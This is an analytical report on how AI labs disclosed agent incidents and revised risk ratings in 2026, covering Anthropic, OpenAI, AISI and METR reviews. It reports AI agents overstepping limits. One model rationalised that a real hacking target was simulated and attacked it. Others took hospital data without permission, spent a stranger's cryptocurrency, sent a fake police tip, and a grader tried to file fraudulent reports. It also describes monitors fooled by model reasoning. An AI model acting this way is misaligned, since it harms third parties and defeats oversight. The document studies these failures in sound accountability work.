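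| Claude Mythos 5 | Talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation | The most worrying case, because stronger evidence of a real target made little difference until it was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Stopped once it realised that its target was real | Stopped perhaps by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns |

Anthropic's assessment of the internal research model is a clear example of outcome bias. In July, Anthropic presented the model's decision to stop as the behaviour it most wanted to see and as a reason for "cautious optimism". It warned that three isolated cases could not establish a trend, but still credited the model for how a single run had ended. By rerunning the transcript, investigators could see how else the same model might have behaved. Few other kinds of postmortem allow this, because nobody can return a pilot or a surgeon to the same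 moment repeatedly.

Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. That is a reasonable excuse for an incomplete account, but the July report already contained some of the evidence against its own explanation. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Anthropic reported this but still suggested that the models' mistake was reasonable. It could have published the facts on 30 July and left the cause open.

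Anthropic's July explanation was more convenient for the company than its September one, because a faulty connection can be fixed quickly, whereas a tendency to rationalise may be present in models it is already selling. The July report also ended with a list of contrasts with OpenAI's incident, most of them flattering to Anthropic. The September account is more believable because it went against the company's interests. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

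When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, one type was misled in the same way. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three main incidents, and those that check for dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two.

In its September account, Anthropic said it found no single root cause in its training. It also found that two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs in a simulated version of the incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That supports the July suggestion that newer models behave better. But the newer models acted only after stating, this time correctly, that they were in a simulation. Nobody knows how often they would do the same on the real internet.

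METR's investigation could answer some of these questions. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gave METR broad access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings, so the revised explanation still comes only from Anthropic. METR (2026) also wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update.

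### AISI's parallel account

AISI, an outside tester, found Mythos 5's unauthorised actions and was the first to report them publicly, on 4 August. Anthropic responded 80 days later with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as a new independent report by AISI.

This arrangement has an advantage over the one at OpenAI because AISI ran the tests itself and did not depend on the developer to choose which transcripts it saw. Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum, and they published their disagreement about why newer models had behaved better. Outsiders rarely learn of competing explanations for the same evidence when a company investigates alone.

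However, AISI was not a neutral observer of everything that went wrong, because it had deliberately allowed internet access. This was its standard practice for hacking tests at the time but no longer is. An inquiry into the whole incident would have to examine AISI's decisions as well as the model's behaviour.

### Incidents found months later

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its agents misbehaved. In September, it published the first six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, the page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

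The four newest reports all concerned events in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to finish a task. In both cases the model had expressed doubts in its written reasoning about whether it should go ahead, so the warning was in OpenAI's records for weeks before anyone read it.

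These cases also weaken the description of the Hugging Face incident as an outlier. Even if none was as serious, they show agents exceeding their permissions in several unrelated settings during the same months. They also give reason for caution about using AI to review AI. An automated grader did not consistently mark down the model that took the hospital data, and in the most recent incident on the page, from 6 October, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

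Anthropic published a similar set of cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorted the cases into four categories and judged that they had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request, but said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

The Philadelphia police soon identified themselves as one of those affected. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a made-up witness statement to their website for unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for taking two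 months to report the incident.

Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of that time. It found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). In most of the recent cases with known dates, the labs took much longer to find an incident than to make it public.

| Incident | Time until the lab found it | Time from then until publication |
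|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | 9 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency payment | More than 2 months | About 2 to 6 weeks |
| Anthropic: earliest of the first three incidents | About 3 months | 6 days |
| Anthropic: incident from January | About 7 months | A few weeks at most |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 72 days | 11 days |

The delay was shortest in the Hugging Face case because a victim was already investigating. When nobody outside the lab noticed an incident, the delay lasted months. A rule requiring quick disclosure would therefore do little by itself, because the time limit would usually start only when the lab discovered the incident.

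The police tip also shows how much can depend on a company's judgment of severity. On 9 September, when the tip was nearly two months old, Anthropic announced that its search of 481 million transcripts had found no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. The announcement is consistent with the tip, since Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe, but it did not mean that nothing else had gone wrong. The harm was small partly because the notification of the tip happened to land in a police spam folder. Detectives might otherwise have spent time on it or raised a family's hopes.

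### Comparing labs that publish different amounts

Other companies have explained their failures more briefly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions and promised to review such changes more strictly. Two months later, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI blamed an update that had altered the bot's instructions for 16 hours. Both explanations are plausible, but the second failure suggests that the first fixes were too narrow.

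In February 2024, Google explained why its Gemini model had produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Google had trained the model to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range made no sense, and the model had also become overcautious. Like xAI's statements, this explanation concerned a product's public failure, so Google could hardly have stayed silent.

The detailed accounts above of agents attacking outside systems come from OpenAI, Anthropic and the organisations that tested their models. They are not evidence that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI had fewer such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents escaped from tests, falsified results or did things their users did not want. METR wants outside researchers to lead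 or review the investigations of the worst cases.

A lab that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. Anthropic went from no known incidents of this kind to four in under two months, although all four had already happened. It also had to publicly retract an explanation, which a company that stops at its first explanation never has to do. If customers and regulators judge labs only by the number of known incidents, they will penalize the labs that search most thoroughly.

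Better comparisons would include how long incidents went unnoticed, what share of them the lab found without help from a victim or a competitor, and how thoroughly it searched. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did well on the first two in the summer of 2026, which outsiders can tell only because both companies published the dates.

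## How AI labs have revised their own risk ratings

An incident can also give a lab reason to change its risk ratings. The lab may raise a current rating because its models have become more dangerous or because it trusts its evidence less. It may also correct an old rating and admit that the one it published was wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic raised a current rating and corrected an old one. It had also reworded two of its capability thresholds since its previous report, which makes the conclusions of the two reports harder to compare.

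### What "very low" was meant to assert

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage. In it, Bowman and colleagues assessed the risk that a model would act on misaligned aims and so contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and gave no probability. They wrote that they were describing what they took the risk to be, not arguing that it had fallen below a limit set in advance. The rating covered the summer of 2025 and mainly one model, Claude Opus 4.

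Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. These beliefs are easier to check than the rating they support, because a later discovery could contradict either one. An internal team and METR (2025), which saw an unredacted version, both accepted the rating but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

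In February 2026, Anthropic rated four kinds of risk for the company as a whole. It defined catastrophe as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For sabotage, it was most concerned about acts that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to at least 3%. The sabotage rating was a judgment about how likely such acts were, so a model that breaks into a stranger's website during a test can at most weaken the reasons for believing the rating, not prove it wrong.

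Anthropic also described two situations as a rough scale for the risk. This kind of sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did such work with very little oversight, though that would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Anthropic's use of AI has since moved towards the second situation. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It is harder to tell from outside how closely people checked that code.

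Anthropic considered both how much risk it adds to the risk from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. These amounts can differ, because a lab adds little risk if its rivals are equally careless, even when the combined risk is high. Anthropic's summary gave only one label per risk, so anyone checking a label later has to decide which amount it refers to.

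### The staff survey on automated research

The February report rated the risk from automated research as "very low". The danger is that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power within or between countries, or that a model with dangerous goals could gain the means to do great harm. Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all the necessary work.

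Sixteen people responded. The lowest answer they could choose was "under 50%", so people who would have said 45% or 1% had to pick the same option. A reader judging a rating of "very low" would mainly want to know which of those they meant. Five respondents gave a different answer at first, and Anthropic contacted them again. One person never answered directly, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

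Because respondents do misread questions, it was reasonable for Anthropic to go back to people whose answers looked odd, but it needed to go back to the others too. Suppose 16 people are evenly split on whether a model can do the work, and two on each side misread the question and give the wrong answer. The errors cancel out, so the first count of eight against eight is correct. If the company then contacts only those who said yes, it corrects two mistakes but misses the two people who wrongly said no, and ends up with six against ten. A second contact from an employer may also suggest to staff which answer it was hoping for.

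The sample was also small. Even if 15 randomly chosen staff had all said no, up to 18% of all staff could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size, framing and coarse answers. METR's own research had also shown that people's answers to similar questions can be badly calibrated. One of the 16 answers was a missing reply that had been recorded as reassurance, and METR treated this error as a significant problem in its own right. The error hardly changes the total, but a reader who finds it will reasonably wonder about the parts that nobody outside Anthropic could check.

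METR's broader objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it can do all of it. This objection would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. A few months later, the debate was about this possibility.

### Why a right conclusion does not vindicate the method

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had run its own evaluations of the model, and there were no public reports of the model automating any important field of research.

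Anthropic could not have relied on evidence that did not exist when it released the model. Crediting the survey because later evidence supported the same answer would be outcome bias. It would also encourage the company to keep using a method whose value depends on how it performs when the answer is yes.

Some invented numbers show how little such a survey might add. Suppose the chance that a model can automate research is 5% before anyone asks the staff. If it can't, the survey comes back reassuring 95% of the time. If it can, the coarse answers and selective follow-up still produce a reassuring result 60% of the time. The chance after a reassuring survey is then:

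(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.032

The survey lowered the estimate from 5% to 3.2%. A survey that gave false reassurance only 10% of the time would have lowered it to about 0.6%. Both surveys would have given the right answer for a weak model like this one, so their records would look the same until they were used on a more capable model. Meta's weak hacking test was right about its model in the same way.

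METR asked Anthropic for a larger sample, finer-grained answers, different framing and other evidence that would reveal progress earlier. It published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one allowing for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers use the original. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. Anyone judging a rating later needs the first version, because a repaired argument would make Anthropic's original support for the rating look stronger than it was.

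### Eleven months without weapons filters

In the August report, Anthropic corrected its February rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It had rated the risk "very low but not negligible", but now considers it to have been low at that time, one step higher on its scale.

The reason was a gap in Anthropic's filters. Since May 2025, the company had used automated filters to block its more capable models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to help train them. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what would have been blocked, so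 nobody could find a suspicious conversation without searching the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about, individuals or small groups with limited resources. Anthropic wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, someone who tries to draw harmful answers out of a model.

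In February, Anthropic listed among its protections that it manually vetted users who were exempt from the filters. The contractors were exempt in practice, but Anthropic had not vetted them. Testing the filters more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem, because they may have worked well wherever they were running. Anthropic later admitted that in February it had not considered these platforms a source of risk.

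The company then searched for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed on the platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The breakdown below is derived from the figures in The Next Web.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
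| Everyone else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence that misuse was not widespread, but the search was least thorough among red-teamers, where an attacker might have been. Anthropic had identified a red-teaming job as a way for an attacker to get access, and a red-teamer who asked for help with a pathogen would have seemed to be doing the job. A random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts turned up nothing concerning, but if 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a sample that size would still have missed them all about 5% of the time. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with searching 133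 million exchanges.

The search also depended on how often Sonnet 5 missed a dangerous conversation. Anthropic knew that some contractors had been paid to seek harmful biological content in the red-teaming exercises, so it could have estimated the miss rate by checking what share of their attempts the model flagged. A low share would have made clean results from other contractors less reassuring.

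Anthropic raised its February risk rating even though it had found no harm. This was the right correction because the rating concerned the company's exposure, which was real whether or not anyone exploited it. Anthropic could have protected its record by citing the clean search and leaving the rating alone. The gap closed in April, but Anthropic did not publish the new rating until 14 August.

Anthropic also wrote that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is sound. If a company secures all ten ways it has listed to reach a model and then discovers an eleventh, it learns that its list was incomplete and should think a twelfth more likely than it did before.

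Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that response depended on the outsider's tip. Nobody stole the model itself or reached customer data.

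According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search for hacking incidents missed a fourth case for a similar reason. The lesson about unknown gaps therefore applies to Anthropic's other ratings as well as the one it corrected.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", it was assessing the models it had in July 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, not correcting what it had written about Opus 4.6 in February. It had renamed the category from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings", but it still assessed the same eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, so the two ratings are roughly comparable.

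Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. It said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it had chosen "low" because it was less certain. The decision was contested inside the company, according to a review by Claude that Anthropic included in the report.

A company can keep an argument and still reject its conclusion if it becomes less confident that the argument is right. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. A company that is 99% sure of its argument should estimate the risk at about 0.15%. If incidents reduce its confidence to 90%, the estimate rises to 0.59%, about four times as high. For very small risks, the chance that the argument is wrong can easily affect the estimate more than the figure the argument produces.

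The argument itself divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some is unknown and pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a wide range of situations. The rest is unknown and appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three quantities and then adds up the results:

Risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

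Anthropic described the quantities mostly in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and multiplying such vague estimates makes the result even vaguer. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 5%, and safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work leave 30% to 50% of the harm, the product of those two alone ranges from 0.3% to 2.5%. Two readers who accept the same wording could therefore disagree about the risk by a factor of about eight.

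The quantities also depend on each other. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to Anthropic's claim that safeguards would probably limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that if a model were misaligned across many situations and nobody had noticed, its monitors would already have failed, so Anthropic should expect less from its safeguards in that case. The objection is strong, and Anthropic concedes part of it by accepting that many of its claims would fail if models turned out to be good at hiding what they do.

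Mowshowitz is also unconvinced by the list of eight routes. The company wrote the list and then explained how it had dealt with each item, so the list cannot show how well the company would handle a danger it had not thought of. He suggests that such a list would be better evidence if the people who designed the safeguards had not prepared for the cases on it. They had not prepared for the failures on the contractor platforms, and the safeguards did badly there.

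He agrees with the final rating of "low", but thinks Anthropic had less choice about the rating than it implied. One of Anthropic's supporting claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, where someone trains a model to misbehave, is low. The overall risk includes this one, so it could not have been "very low" if that claim was accurate.

METR also examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, so they could test its reasoning but not the evidence behind it.

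Anthropic's stated reason for the increase raises the question of whether its February rating was right. It became less certain because models had behaved badly in ways its methods had not predicted, and it had used similar methods for the February rating. The fourth hacking incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of that rating, and took place in January, before Anthropic published the rating. Nobody at the company knew about the incident, so the rating may have been a fair judgment at the time, but the case for reopening it is about as good as it was for the weapons rating.

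### Whether the July models had crossed a threshold

In August, Anthropic judged automated research against a capability threshold as well as assessing its risk. The threshold is meant as an early warning and is reached when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not believe it had reached the threshold, but was less confident of this than before.

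METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, as Anthropic had said, but that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the risk is high.

METR had read a private version of the report that was worded differently from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated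 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it gave little sense of how close the decision had been. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". When an estimate is this near a threshold, the chance that the threshold has been crossed is close to 50%, which readers can't tell from a plain "not yet".

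Anthropic's measurements were also getting less useful. In February, its tests of research ability were becoming too easy, and it hoped to develop new ways to assess that ability. By August, the clearest of the existing tests no longer registered improvements. Two of the remaining measures differed on how far Model 2 was ahead of Mythos 5. On a general index of capabilities, it led by about 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, which was below the 54.8% scored by the older Mythos Preview.

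A larger METR study covered the following months. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR team estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot verify much of the conclusion.

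The October figure alone does not show that Anthropic was wrong in August. Progress was accelerating, and a model that appeared in September could raise the October estimate without changing what was true in July. METR avoided conflating the two periods by judging the July models separately, and it claimed only that a crossing was plausible.

The threshold concerns acceleration from AI, so the cause of the faster pace matters too. According to Brinsa, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. Some of the apparent speed-up may also reflect a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

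Staff opinion was worrying in this study, after being reassuring in February. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees reported that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It had been similarly unimpressed by the February answers, and that consistency is a reason to trust its judgment of both.

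METR's finding also went against what many outsiders had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not foreseen substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. He also cites Anthropic's estimate of a speed-up of 1.5 or more, published with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before METR's report. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The filing may lean towards caution, because a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to warn of whatever might go wrong, but it is still a considerable change from "not yet" in under three months.

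Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, went further than her colleagues and argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds

Cotra applied the version of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic had rewritten the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons since the February report.

| | Automated research | Novel chemical and biological weapons |
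|---|---|---|
| Earlier wording | AI compresses two years of progress into one | AI can "significantly help" threat actors |
| New wording | Progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Anthropic in August | Not met, with less confidence | Not met, though models may give significant help |
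| Outside view | Plausibly crossed (METR) | New wording too narrow on its own (Mowshowitz) |

For automated research, there is a good case that this was clarification. The old phrase could refer to the pace of progress or to the productivity of researchers, which are very different measures. In Cotra's simple model, a lab's progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone means finding better methods perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both experiments and labour. If the two are equally important, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. This gives a factor of between four and nine, after Cotra allows for some of the acceleration not being due to AI. She raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

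Under the other reading, AI would only have to double the researchers' labour. In the same model, that would make methods improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two) and speed up overall progress by only 20% to 30%, so Anthropic would have crossed its threshold much earlier. The new wording adopts the more demanding interpretation, which fits the original phrase about years of progress better, though the choice could look convenient for Anthropic.

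The new wording also made it easier to challenge the company. Because it specifies a baseline and a factor, METR could compare 1.97 with 2, and Cotra could argue publicly that the condition was met. The wording is still open to some interpretation, because "fastest sustained pace" depends on which months count as sustained, and Anthropic might choose a different baseline period from METR's.

The change to the weapons threshold is harder to defend. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet usefully help well-resourced groups trying to make novel weapons. By August it accepted that its models might provide significant help to the relevant groups. That admission would have come close to conceding that the models had crossed the threshold under its old wording, "significantly help", but they had not crossed it under the new wording.

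Anthropic can argue that "significantly help" was never a workable standard, because a good search engine or a textbook significantly helps a weapons programme and nobody treats either as a catastrophic risk. A standard based on scarce expertise is more specific. If only a few hundred people in the world can carry out some step, a model that does it for anyone who asks removes a real barrier. Testers can study this directly by checking whether a team without the specialist can complete the step with the model's help.

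But a group that already has specialists could still use a model to work faster, avoid dead ends or combine knowledge from several fields, and the new threshold would not cover these uses. Mowshowitz thinks a model substituting for experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. He finds the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable.

Mowshowitz is more troubled by labs' habit of rewriting thresholds. Thresholds were meant to make a lab decide in advance what it would do if a model reached a given level, because a company with a finished model and a release date can easily find reasons why the level should not count. He now expects labs to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no model has technically crossed a threshold. He thinks they have mostly made sensible decisions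 so far. But thresholds were supposed to make case-by-case decisions unnecessary, and outsiders have nothing to check such decisions against.

Banning labs from ever relaxing their rules would also be a mistake, because they would then write very weak ones. A lab can change a threshold without hiding a change of standard by judging the same model under both versions and publishing both results. The *AI 2027* forecasters did something similar when they reported their accuracy under two methods of averaging. If Anthropic had written that its models plausibly met the old weapons threshold but did not meet the new one, readers could have decided whether the new one was better. On the available evidence, the research and weapons thresholds both became clearer, but the weapons threshold also became more lenient.

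### Whether other labs have reopened a rating

No other leading AI lab is known to have published a similar correction. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had released anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI reversed its decision to release the flattering version of GPT-4o and fixed two errors in its forecasts of misbehaviour, and Google DeepMind recalculated a score on a test of research skills. But neither company said in these corrections that it had publicly understated a danger.

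OpenAI's August announcement about Astra's hacking ability was a precaution about a new model. It looks similar, but OpenAI did not say that it had misjudged an earlier model.

The way labs publish their risk ratings makes it easy to revise one without saying so. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly rate a particular model when they release it. If a lab places its next model in a higher category, readers will assume that the new model is more capable. The lab may also have improved its tests and realised that the previous model belonged in the higher category too, but it doesn't have to say so in a document about the new model. By then it may be about to retire the old model, which removes most of the practical reason to reassess it.

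Anthropic's risk reports cover the whole company at a stated date, so readers could compare the August report with the one from February. Such a report is also a more natural place to describe the filtering gap than a document about one model, because the gap affected every protected model that contractors used. A lab that publishes only when it releases a model might fix a gap like this without having an obvious place to mention it.

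A lab that has published no corrections may have judged its risks well, may not have looked for gaps, or may have found some and not disclosed them. The absence of corrections is therefore weak evidence about how good its ratings were. Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic to have made mistakes at least as bad as those in its August report, but he was surprised that it disclosed them.

Old ratings matter most for models that anyone can download, such as those Meta and several Chinese labs have released. A developer that discovers it underestimated the risk of such a model can warn people but cannot add a safeguard to the copies already on thousands of computers, whereas Anthropic could extend its filters to the contractor platforms in April.

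Outside ratings at regular intervals would make revisions easier to see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI start operating without permission or oversight. It covers all four companies over the same month, 16 February to 16 March, so a second round using the same methods would show which had improved. METR would also need to review its own conclusions, and a later edition could state whether they would have changed had its assessors known about Anthropic's January incident, which nobody found until August.

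## What outside review adds and what limits it

Even when a lab corrects its own risk rating, its reasons for doing without outside reviewers are not enough to make its verdict on itself reliable. The lab can argue that its staff know the models best, would suffer from a mistake, and have already published findings that embarrassed their employer, and each of these claims is partly true.

### Three reasons to trust a lab's own review

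A lab's staff know more about its models than any outsider does. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew heavily on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. But people who design a safeguard tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system, with similar results. Both exercises depended on the labs' cooperation for access, which is a reason to combine outsiders with insiders instead of relying on either alone.

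The second premise, that labs bear the cost of their errors, is true only up to a point. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a company $5 billion but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so at Anthropic's initial stock market value of $1.5 trillion, its own expected loss is at most $1.5 billion. Early release is therefore profitable for the company even though the expected harm is 20 times what it earns. The staff would suffer in the disaster too, but so would everyone else, and most people would not share the $5 billion.

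*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had criticised Anthropic. Amodei answers doubts about the company's motives by saying it has often put safety ahead of revenue. His examples include strict biological filters, a delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot. Calvin's own list includes Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk, which Amodei defends as necessary flexibility. Amodei's examples are fair evidence that the company cares about safety. They are much weaker evidence that it rates its risks accurately, because people who care about a danger can still misjudge how well they have dealt with it.

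The third premise is that labs publish embarrassing findings, but outsiders can't distinguish a lab that found five serious failures and published them all from one that found fifty and published five. Even a disclosure that is hard to explain as a tactic doesn't show how many other findings stayed private. Anthropic, for example, raised its old weapons rating although its search had found no harm and it could easily have kept quiet. An outside reviewer could estimate the share of findings a lab publishes by picking incidents at random from its internal log and checking which ones it had published.

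Labs also choose how to describe what they disclose. Calvin pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company later backed away from that description, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei accepts the company could have handled the letter better. An outsider who had seen the transcripts might have objected before the letter was sent.

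### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An outside reviewer may be no better than the lab if the lab can choose, reward and dismiss the reviewer. The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013).

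Gujarat required many factories to have their pollution audited every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
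2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of smoke and dust, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives, not from the kind of people who became auditors.

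Factory emissions were also about 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. The trial changed four things together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money and how much from the repeated measurements.

The comparison with AI holds in one important respect, since labs choose their reviewers and can decline to invite them back. METR takes no money from labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. Access to unreleased models matters even more, because METR could buy tokens but could not buy that access.

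Gyges also objects to METR's social and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It received $10 million of its recent funding through a RAND Corporation programme that had been funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits that he cannot prove it. METR also has other funding, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026.

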